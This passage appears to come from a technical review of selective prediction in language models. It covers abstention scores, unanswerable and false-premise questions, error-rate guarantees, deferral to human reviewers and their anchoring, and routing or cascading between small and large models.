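Some scores can't reach a low error rate at any useful coverage. Semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same answer in every sample, whether that answer is right or wrong. No cutoff can separate the right answers from the wrong ones in this group, so the group's error rate limits how low the system's error rate can go. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) call this limit a risk floor in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores they tested could not bring the error rate down to 15% at more than trivial coverage.

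The researchers added a probe that predicts correctness from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and used logistic regression to combine its output with the entropy score. They tested this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of 1,000 questions, with about 150 from each held out for testing. The table shows AUROC on trivia questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
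|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the two generally helps, but their full results are more mixed. Compared with semantic entropy alone, the combination raised AUROC in only five of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, and improved the risk-coverage curve in seven. They also used separate questions to choose cutoffs for target error rates from 5% to 30%, then measured how far the actual error rate was from the target. The combination came closer than semantic entropy alone in five of the 12 pairings. Many of the differences are small for a test of 150 questions.

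Semantic entropy and this probe both flag questions the model is unreliable on. The study tested only one way to flag individual wrong answers, the average log-likelihood of the answer's tokens. Adding it to the probe changed AUROC by between −0.009 and 0.015, but the study doesn't show how much a stronger signal of this kind would add.

Terven and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B to predict which of the original model's answers were right, using one greedy and three sampled answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. They calibrated this selector on another 500 questions, along with P(True), the original model's own estimate of the probability that an answer is right. They then tested both on 2,000 new trivia questions. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage was 30.9% with the selector and 20.2% with P(True), and the error rate among delivered answers was 14.5% and 23.0%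 respectively. At the 0.85 threshold, P(True) let through only two answers. The test used only one model answer per question, so the selector's gain may come partly from recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers.

The selector did worse on NQ-Open, where the researchers kept the calibration from the trivia questions. To score higher than a system that never answers, the selector must give answers that are right more often than the threshold. Its answers were right 54% of the time at the 0.65 threshold and 66% at 0.85, so never answering would have scored higher. Exact-match grading made the results look somewhat worse than they were. A person who checked 150 responses from both datasets, with help from an AI model, found 40 right answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting the checked responses brought the selector's score on NQ-Open close to zero, but not above it.

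The same researchers also used reinforcement learning to teach the model itself to say "I don't know". They compared several reward schemes, but the differences varied too much between training runs to show which worked best.

### Questions with no right answer

Someone might ask what year Benjamin Franklin became president of the United States. He never did, so every year is wrong and p is zero. In principle, the threshold rule already covers this case, but a model may name a year as confidently as it would for a real president.

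In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether scores that detect wrong answers also detect questions of this kind. The study used five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and, for most of them, 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark. Wagner trained one simple type of classifier separately on answer confidence (the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token) and on the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

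Answer confidence separated right from wrong answers to answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 for four models and 0.64 for the largest. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the hidden-state score. Answer confidence was about as high on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones the models got wrong. The hidden-state score grouped the answerable questions a model got wrong with those it got right. It did so even when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the training data, so the training labels alone can't explain the grouping.

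A control using only the question's text makes the hidden-state result less impressive. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, which contains real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". About a quarter of CREPE's questions rest on a false assumption, and the test used 500 of those and 500 ordinary questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

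| Score | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word frequencies in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Classifier on hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

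The hidden state still gave the best scores, but they were much lower. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, reached 0.74 to 0.78. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so part of what they learned carries over to real questions.

Wagner also used matched items about capitals, languages and currencies so that the wording wouldn't give away the answer. Scores from inside the model reached 0.80 to 1.00 in five tests, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for scores based on the output. The "unknown" cases were real countries that small models have learned little about, such as Nauru, so these tests measure whether a model has learned the facts, not whether a question can be answered.

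### Correcting a false premise

The most helpful response to a false premise is often to correct it. Wagner instructed the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering, and tested this on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. Another version gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated least answerable. The table shows how often the model challenged the premise.

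| Use of the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, false premise | Llama-3.1-8B, sound premise | Qwen2.5-7B, false premise | Qwen2.5-7B, sound premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| On a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| On the 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the instruction always on, the models often produced unfounded objections. One response included the false claim that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The probe made the challenges more selective but also left more false premises unchallenged.

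In the study, where half the questions had false premises, the probe raised the share of Llama's challenges that were aimed at a false premise from 56% to 75%. This is well short of the rough tripling of precision that Wagner reports. If only a quarter of questions had false premises, as in CREPE as a whole, the same challenge rates would raise that share from 30% to 50%, so half of the challenges would still be false alarms.

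A model can also be right to challenge a question but give a wrong correction. When the instruction was always on, Llama correctly challenged 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen 61%, according to an automatic check against CREPE's reference corrections. The check missed some good corrections that were worded differently from the references.

### Guarantees from held-out answers

Once a developer has fixed a cutoff, they can use new graded answers to put an upper bound on the error rate. If the system delivers 59 answers from a held-out set and all are right, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, because a system with a 5% error rate would get all 59 right with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. To make the same claim with one wrong answer, the developer needs 93 delivered answers, and with two wrong, 124. To show that the error rate is below 1%,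 they need 299 delivered answers with no errors. These counts exclude questions the system declines, so if it answers only 20% of questions, the developer needs about 300 questions to get 59 answers.

The general form of this calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Wagner used it to set separate limits on two kinds of mistake. The system could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and deliver at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable ones. Both limits had to hold simultaneously with 90% confidence. The second limit differs from selective risk because it is a share of the model's wrong answers, not of the delivered answers.

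Wagner's main policy delivers an answer only if the answerability score and the answer confidence score each clear their own cutoff. The study compared this policy with ones that use either score alone or combine both into one learned score. The table shows the share of right answers that each policy delivered on the test questions. A tick means both limits passed on the separate certification set.

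| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence alone | 0.12 ✓ | 0.38 | 0.27 ✓ | 0.31 ✓ | 0.41 |
| Answerability alone | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.55 ✓ | 0.44 ✓ | 0.35 ✓ |
| One combined score | 0.88 ✓ | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 ✓ | 0.47 |
| Two cutoffs | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 ✓ | 0.47 ✓ |

The two cutoffs passed on only two of the five models. Wagner describes them as the only policy that passed for Qwen2.5-14B, but in the detailed results, answerability alone also passed. Two cutoffs still let an operator report each type of mistake separately, which is harder with a single combined score.

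The samples are too small to rank the policies. Llama's test set had 16 right answers, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.81 is one answer. The certification sets had only 18 to 23 wrong answers each. Even a system that withholds all 18 wrong answers can't get an upper bound below about 15%, which helps explain why the study used a limit as loose as 50%.

Wagner also repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data for four of the models. The two-cutoff policy passed in 18 to 68 of the splits, depending on the model. When it passed, it rarely exceeded a limit on the test questions, at most one time in 18.

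On CREPE, an answerability cutoff held four of the five models to answering at most 15% of false-premise questions. But it allowed answers to only 9% to 25% of the questions without a false premise.

### What breaks a guarantee

Trying many cutoffs on the same graded answers and keeping the most permissive one that meets the target error rate doesn't guarantee that target, because some cutoffs will pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with 25 graded answers and a target of 20%, in which a published rule of this kind produces an error rate of 20.8%.

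*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the upper confidence bound on the error rate to meet the target, not just the observed rate. If a developer tries many cutoffs, the procedure must still account for the search. Kotte starts at the strictest cutoff, moves to a looser one only after a pass, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify a bad cutoff only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and the bound limits the chance of that. *I-CALM* (2026) runs such a sequence from several starting points and divides the permitted chance of certifying a bad cutoff among them.

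The simplest solution is to choose the cutoff on one set of answers and certify it on another. Wang, Ye and colleagues start from a cutoff certified this way and loosen it by a limited amount. With Qwen2.5-32B on commonsense questions and a 20% target error rate, this raised coverage from 67% to 78%, with an error rate of about 8%. The rule without a guarantee let almost every answer through with an error rate of 16%, also within the target. Requiring a guarantee can therefore greatly reduce coverage even when the simpler rule would have met the target.

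**New kinds of questions.** The calculation assumes that future questions resemble the held-out ones. When Kotte moved cutoffs from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cutoff after each graded answer didn't fix this, though it reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the questions changed gradually. This method also requires someone to keep grading answers after deployment.

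An average error rate can hide a much higher rate on some groups of questions, even if nothing changes over time. An overall rate of 5% could mean 3% on nine-tenths of the delivered answers and 23% on the rest. Salem and colleagues therefore designed their method to control the error rate within groups of questions.

**Wrong labels.** Random grading mistakes usually make a system too cautious. Most delivered answers are right, so a random mistake is more likely to mislabel a right answer as wrong than the reverse. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%, but the system never exceeded its error limit. Flipping 1% reduced coverage by about two percentage points.

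Accepting wrong answers is a more dangerous mistake for a model judge than rejecting right ones, because it makes the measured error rate too low. If a judge accepts half of all wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a measured error rate of 4% means a true rate of 8%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for both kinds of mistake by having people label a small sample. It uses the labels to estimate how often the judge makes each kind, then adjusts the pass mark to allow for those mistakes and for the uncertainty in the estimate.

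A system can meet a limit on errors by answering very few questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore also require a minimum coverage, and their procedure issues no certificate unless it can establish that both the error limit and the coverage requirement are met. They tested it in 1,024 simulated settings where the questions changed after calibration. The procedure issued certificates in 583 settings when it had exact information about how the mix of questions had changed, but in only eight when it had to estimate the change from data. None of the certificates were false. The procedure issued no certificate in a test on real data, where the questions changed from ones about Wikipedia articles to ones about news stories.

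## Handing a case to a person

A system can pass a question to a person instead of leaving it unanswered. The rule for abstention used a fixed penalty for declining to answer, but the penalty for deferral depends on the person, who takes time, makes mistakes and can handle only a limited number of cases.

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, q the chance that the person's answer would be right, L the loss from an error and f the person's fee. The system should defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the fee plus the person's expected loss:

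L(1 − p) > f + L(1 − q), which simplifies to p < q − f/L.

Suppose an error costs 100 and the fee for handing a case to a person is 5. A person who is right 90% of the time costs 5 + 10 = 15 per case on average, so they should take cases where the model is less than 85% likely to be right. A person who is right 60% of the time costs 5 + 40 = 45, so they should take only cases where the model is less than 55% likely to be right.

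A person's skill also varies by question. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of contract questions and 55% of tax questions, the model is right on 65% of each, and the two topics are equally common. If the rule uses the reviewer's average accuracy of 75%, it defers every question, at a cost of 30 each. With a separate q for each topic, it defers only the contract questions, which halves the reviewer's work and lowers the average cost to 22.5 per question.

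Developers should measure q on the cases the system actually defers, because these are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether wildlife-camera images contained an animal, using only images that a model had deferred. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified.

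### Learning to defer

Older methods for letting a classifier reject a case apply the same penalty to every rejection. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that penalty with the loss of whoever decides next, and called this learning to defer. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise, they can reject different cases. In one of their examples, a model is unreliable on melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even less accurate on them, so the model should decide those cases itself despite its uncertainty.

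Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from records of an expert's decisions. They add a "defer" output to a classifier that already has one output for each label. If y is the true label, m is the expert's decision and s is the share of probability the classifier gives each output, the loss for one case is

−log s(y) − [m = y] log s(defer).

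The second term encourages deferral only on cases the expert got right, because it is zero on all others. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the most likely label gets a share of p/(1 + q) and "defer" gets q/(1 + q). Choosing the largest output therefore means deferring when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right, which is the cost rule with a fee of zero. The loss can also include fees that vary by case.

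Mozannar and Sontag's deferral decision depends only on the input, so it flags questions rather than individual answers. This is no disadvantage for a classifier that always makes the same prediction for the same input, but a language model's answers vary, so a deferral rule that also uses the answer can do better. Developers who can't retrain the language model can still estimate p and q separately and apply the cost rule, but the model then can't specialise in the cases where the expert is weak.

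### What each flag sends

A system that flags questions can send the bare question to a person as soon as it arrives. The person sees no draft that might sway them, and a manager can assign staff by topic. But the system also sends questions that the model would have answered correctly. A system that flags answers needs the model to write a draft first, and usually sends that draft to the person with a warning. This takes longer and risks anchoring, where the person's judgement stays too close to the draft.

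The table applies the cost rule to the two invented pools of 1,000 questions. The person has a 90% chance of being right on each case, an error costs 100 and the fee is 5. As before, the question flag is perfect, and the answer flag passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Pool and flag | Cases sent to the person | Of these, the model was right on | Model's errors delivered | Person's errors | Total cost |
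|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, question flag | 500 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10,000 |
| A, answer flag | 450 | 50 | 100 | 45 | 16,750 |
| B, question flag | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 100 | 15,000 |
| B, answer flag | 380 | 60 | 80 | 38 | 13,700 |

Sending every question to the person costs 15,000 on either pool. On pool A, the answer flag costs more than that, because 18% of the answers it passes are wrong and a review is worth its cost whenever the chance of an error exceeds 15%. On pool B, the question flag sends every question, while the answer flag avoids 620 reviews and reduces the total cost by 1,300. If seeing the drafts lowered the person's accuracy from 90% to below about 87%, sending every question without a draft would be cheaper.

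Deferring on real data also sends people some cases the model got right. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, had a language model mark pupils' science answers as correct or incorrect, and gave each mark a confidence score. The marks were 70.4% accurate overall, and about 90% accurate after the least confident 40% were set aside. These figures imply that about 16 of every 40 marks set aside were already right.

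### When reviewers are scarce

Suppose staff can review only 380 of the questions in pool B. The question flag can't rank these questions, so the system has to pick 380 at random, and the total cost rises to 30,500. With the answer flag it stays at 13,700. A limit on reviews therefore makes the answer flag much more valuable on this pool.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that the best way to use a fixed share of a person's time is to give them the cases where their accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time on one kind of question and the person 40%, while on another kind the model is right 60% of the time and the person 95%. The person should take the second kind first, even though the model is less reliable on the first.

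When several people or models are available, each case goes to the one with the highest expected accuracy minus a "shadow price", which is higher for those in greater demand. Wu and colleagues estimate accuracy from features of the case known before anyone answers it, so their rule can assign questions by topic.

Deferring a case can also delay others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the cost of this waiting to the fee, so the threshold for deferral falls as the queue grows. In the running example, if one more case adds 10 in waiting costs, the person who is right 90% of the time should take only cases where the model is below 75%. In their tests with Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, taking the queue into account helped when reviewers couldn't keep up with incoming cases, but not when they finished each one before the next arrived.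 They assume the experts are always right.

Their system also has to learn from incomplete feedback, because it gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the case. If it classifies answers at some confidence level as reliable too early, it stops sending them for review and gets no feedback that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy at each confidence level, which makes the system defer more until it has enough evidence.

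The person's accuracy can also change with the workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers who improve as they get used to a task and then get worse as they tire. If a system ignores this, it may keep sending cases to someone who is no longer more accurate than the model.

### A cascade that ends with a person

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) combines a small model, a large model and a human expert. The small model answers first, and one of the models then judges whether the answer is correct, much as in P(True). A calibration step, fitted on 100 graded answers, turns that judgement into an estimated probability that the answer is right and a standard deviation for that estimate. The question goes to the large model if the probability is low, and to the expert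 if the standard deviation is high at either stage.

If the calibration step estimates, with fairly low uncertainty, that the large model's answer has a 40% chance of being right, the system still delivers that answer, whereas the cost rule would hand the case to a person who is right 90% of the time.

The researchers set the system's thresholds by minimising

P(error delivered) + λ_c × expected computing cost + λ_a × P(sent to the expert),

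with λ_a = 0.1. An error counts as 1, so each referral costs a tenth as much as an error. The formula has no term for the expert's mistakes. If the expert were right 90% of the time, each referral would really cost 0.2, twice the assumed amount.

They tested the cascade on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. On three of the sets, its total cost over 1,000 questions by this formula was lower than that of either model paired with the expert. On MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, the benefit was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor. No people took part, and each set's correct answers stood in for the expert's.

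### How people respond to a deferred case

Simulations usually assume that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this by showing each participant 80 deferred images, 20 in each of four conditions. Participants saw a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time with neither and 61.9% with the notice alone. The researchers suggest the notice made people concentrate harder. Across all conditions, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

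Compared with showing neither, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. At those rates, showing a draft helps only if more than 63% of deferred drafts are right. In pool B, only 16% of the drafts the answer flag defers are right, so a system like that should probably hide them. The break-even point will differ between tasks.

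In medicine, a notice had a less helpful effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in short case reports. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI model made a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system replaced some predictions, almost all of them wrong, with the message "the model defers to you" and left the rest visible. The table covers the conditions for which the system withheld predictions from the second group.

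| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatments but not the rise in missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 points among those who had. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may also have affected the results.

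The two studies withheld different amounts of information. When Bondi and colleagues showed their notice alone, it replaced the model's entire output, much as a question flag would. Jabbour and colleagues hid only part of the output, which is closer to an answer flag that removes doubtful claims from a long answer. Developers who withhold only part of an answer should check whether reviewers overlook the missing part.

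Expertise doesn't prevent anchoring. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, so the effect may be smaller when a system warns people about a particular draft.

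### Showing uncertainty within an answer

Some systems show the answer with a measure of uncertainty and leave the user to decide whether to check it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how the level of detail affects what people do. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard yes/no medical questions, each with an answer written by GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays.

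| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% when the display showed no uncertainty. The step scores and a single score both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

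The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty, so level of detail may not explain all the differences in their effects. Word shading used token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's stated uncertainty. The researchers didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and better estimates might have had different effects. Still, developers can't assume that a more detailed warning will make people more careful.

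All three displays describe a particular answer or parts of it, so the experiment doesn't compare answer flags with question flags. No medical trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two directly, and it is less clear whether anyone has done so in law or grading. Cong and colleagues' grading study doesn't settle this because it only simulated handing work to human graders. Bondi and colleagues varied only what reviewers see, and a direct trial would also have to vary which flag selects the cases.

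## Choosing a model and using both flags in one system

A system can also respond to a doubtful case by using a more capable and more expensive model. A cascade makes this choice after scoring the cheaper model's answer, so it has more information than a router, but this adds the cost of generating that answer even when it is discarded.

### What routers and cascades cost

Let s be the price of running the small model on one question and ℓ the price of running the large one. If a share r of questions goes to the large model, a router costs (1 − r)s + rℓ per question on average, and a cascade costs s + rℓ. The difference, rs, is the price of the small model's discarded answers. For 1,000 questions with r = 0.3:

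| Small model's price | Large model's price | Router | Cascade | Large model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3,700 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 6,500 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

A cascade costs more than using the large model for everything once r exceeds 1 − s/ℓ. That limit is 90% at the first pair of prices and 50% at the second. When a question moves up, the user also waits for both models in turn.

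These calculations assume that the router and the cascade choose equally well, but whether they do depends on the questions. Suppose the small model answers questions from the two invented pools at a price of 1. A large model at a price of 10 is right 90% of the time, including on questions the small model gets wrong. The question flag is perfect, and the answer flag passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, as before.

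| Pool and method | Questions sent to the large model | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either pool, large model only | 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| A, router with question flag | 500 | 925 | 5,500 |
| A, cascade with answer flag | 450 | 855 | 5,500 |
| A, router, then answer flag on the small model's answers | about 568 | about 938 | about 6,175 |
| B, router sending 380 questions at random | 380 | 714 | 4,420 |
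| B, cascade with answer flag | 380 | 882 | 4,800 |

On pool A, the router gets 70 more questions right than the cascade at the same cost. Adding the answer flag to the router yields about 13 more right answers at a cost of about 51 each, compared with about 11 each for the router's own gains over the small model. On pool B, the question flag can't rank the questions, and the cascade gets 168 more right for an extra 380.

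### Predicting the gain from a larger model

The example favors the router because it assumes the large model does equally well everywhere. Suppose instead the large model were right only 5% of the time on 250 of pool A's hard questions. The small model's question flag would still send all 250 to the large model, spending 2,500 for no gain. A router needs the difference between the two models' success rates, which a flag for one model doesn't provide.

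Suppose a right answer is worth V, the small and large models cost s and ℓ per question, and their chances of being right are p_small and p_large. Routing a question to the large model is worth it when V(p_large − p_small) > ℓ − s. In a cascade, the system has already paid for the small model, so sending the question on to the large model is worth it only when V(p_large − c) > ℓ, where c is the chance that the small model's answer is right. With V = 20, s = 5 and ℓ = 10, the large model's chance of being right must exceed the small model's by more than 25 percentage points in the router and 50 in the cascade. Developers should estimate p_large on the questions the cascade sends on, since these are often hard for the large model too.

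Moslem and Kelleher describe AutoMix, a cascade in which a small model answers a question and then checks its own answer. The system sends the question to a larger model only if it looks hard but solvable, and keeps the small model's answer if the question looks easy or unsolvable.

### Early routers

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to predict the chance that a strong model's reply would beat a weak model's. They used about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. Any given pair of models had few votes, so the researchers grouped the models into tiers and trained the routers on comparisons between tiers. The routers then chose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much as GPT-4.

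The table shows the share of questions a router had to send to GPT-4 to make up half the gap in scores between the two models.

| Test | Random choice | Best router trained on votes alone | Best router with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended requests) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

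The routers were close to random on the exam and worse than random on mathematics when trained only on votes. Adding about 1,500 graded exam questions, less than 2% of the training data, was enough to make them useful on the exam. The extra data for the other two tests was about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700.

The paper's headline claim, that routing can cut costs by more than half without loss of quality, fits MT Bench best. There, the best router used 3.7 times fewer GPT-4 calls than random choice, at 95% of GPT-4's score. The reduction was 1.4 times on the exam, at 92% of GPT-4's score, and 1.5 times on mathematics, at 87%.

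The same routers worked on two new pairs of models without retraining. With Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, the best router closed 80% of the gap between the two models by sending 29% of questions to the larger one, while random routing had to send 76%. This suggests that the routers had learned more about which questions benefit from a stronger model in general than about what any particular model knows.

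In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) predicted the quality gap between a specific small model and a specific large one. They sampled ten responses from each model and labelled each question with the estimated chance that the small model's response scores at least as well as the large one's. When the large model was much better, this label was zero for almost 90% of questions, which left little for the router to learn from, so they also counted small-model responses that scored within a set margin of the large model's.

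Routing 40% of questions to the smaller model lowered quality by 0.0% when the pair was Llama-2 7B and 13B, by 2.9% for Llama-2 13B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and by 10.3% for a FLAN-T5 model with 800 million parameters and Llama-2 13B. However, pairing models as similar as the two Llama-2 models also saves less. The paper's timings are about 8 seconds per response for the 7B model and 14.6 for the 13B, so making 40% fewer calls to the larger model saves about 18% of the running time.

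Ding and colleagues also chose cutoffs on 500 questions, allowing a quality drop of at most 1%. On new questions, the cutoffs sent 96%, 16% and 5% of questions to the small model for the three pairs. The quality drops were 1.4%, 0.5% and 1.0%, so the first pair exceeded the limit.

Later comparisons are a reason to try simple methods first. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that several sophisticated routers didn't consistently beat simple baselines on LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark. According to *LLMRank* (2025), many routers send most questions to a single model.

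### One probe for each model

To compare success rates directly, a developer can train a separate question flag for each model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* does this with linear probes, using a pool of two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For each question, the router picks the model with the largest value of

(predicted success) − λ × (expected cost),

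with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger λ favours cheaper models. Success means that the majority vote of five samples is right.

The researchers report matching the best single model on MATH, a set of competition problems, at about 70% lower cost. The router's costs below include the small cost of having every model read each question.

| Choice on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
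| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 1 | 89.2% | $5.56 |
| Perfect choice | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Using medium effort for every problem, without a router, also costs about 70% less than high effort and loses only 0.6 points. The router at λ = 0.10 scores 0.7 points higher than medium effort and costs 78 cents more.

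An appendix to the paper tests a simpler choice, between a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. Routing between the two matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and cost 17% less, which is probably a better guide to how much the probes contribute. The appendix calls this system a cascade, but it is a router because it chooses a model using only the question.

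On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the router matched the 93.3% score of high effort and cost about 35% less by the listed prices (the paper gives 37%). The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On grade-school mathematics, the cheap mathematics model was the best single model, and routing gained essentially nothing.

The best λ also varied by benchmark. The router matched the best single model at λ = 0.10 on MATH but needed 0.04 on AIME, where 0.08 gave only 86.7%. The researchers compared these settings on the test problems, but a developer has to choose λ beforehand. The probes became less accurate as reasoning effort increased, which makes routing harder among the models where it could save the most.

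### Scoring the question while the model answers

A system can start generating an answer before deciding whether to use it, as a cascade does, while using little more computation than a router. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a model's middle-layer hidden states for the question. (Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests include a probe with the same name.) The network runs alongside generation and adds less than 0.1% of the computation for a single token. If its score is high, the user gets the answer with no delay. If the score is low, the system can switch to a stronger model after losing less than one token's worth of time.

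The same design can use the answer's tokens too, but it has to wait for the model to generate them. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, AUROC was 0.873 with the question alone and 0.940 with the question and answer. Across three models and four datasets, including the answer raised AUROC by between 1 and 7 points. On multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, AUROC rose by 4.9 points between the first 5% of the answer and the end. A system could therefore check partway through and stop generating an answer that looks likely to be wrong.

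Bhatnagar and colleagues describe a router built on this score but don't measure its accuracy or cost. They do measure how accuracy changes when the system drops the questions with the lowest confidence, but their figures are inconsistent. They report that Qwen's accuracy on trivia rises from 85.7% on all questions to 95.6% at 60% coverage, but their dataset table lists the same model's trivia accuracy as 56.7%. If it were 56.7%, even a perfect ranking of the questions could reach only 94.5% at 60% coverage. They also write that the method can't detect errors learned from incorrect training data or mistakes in reasoning.

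### An early cascade

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) describes a cascade of up to three commercial models. After each model answers, a small text classifier scores the question and answer together. If the score exceeds that model's cutoff, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it calls the next model. For a given budget, an optimiser chooses the order of the models and all the cutoffs together, because changing one cutoff changes which questions reach the later models.

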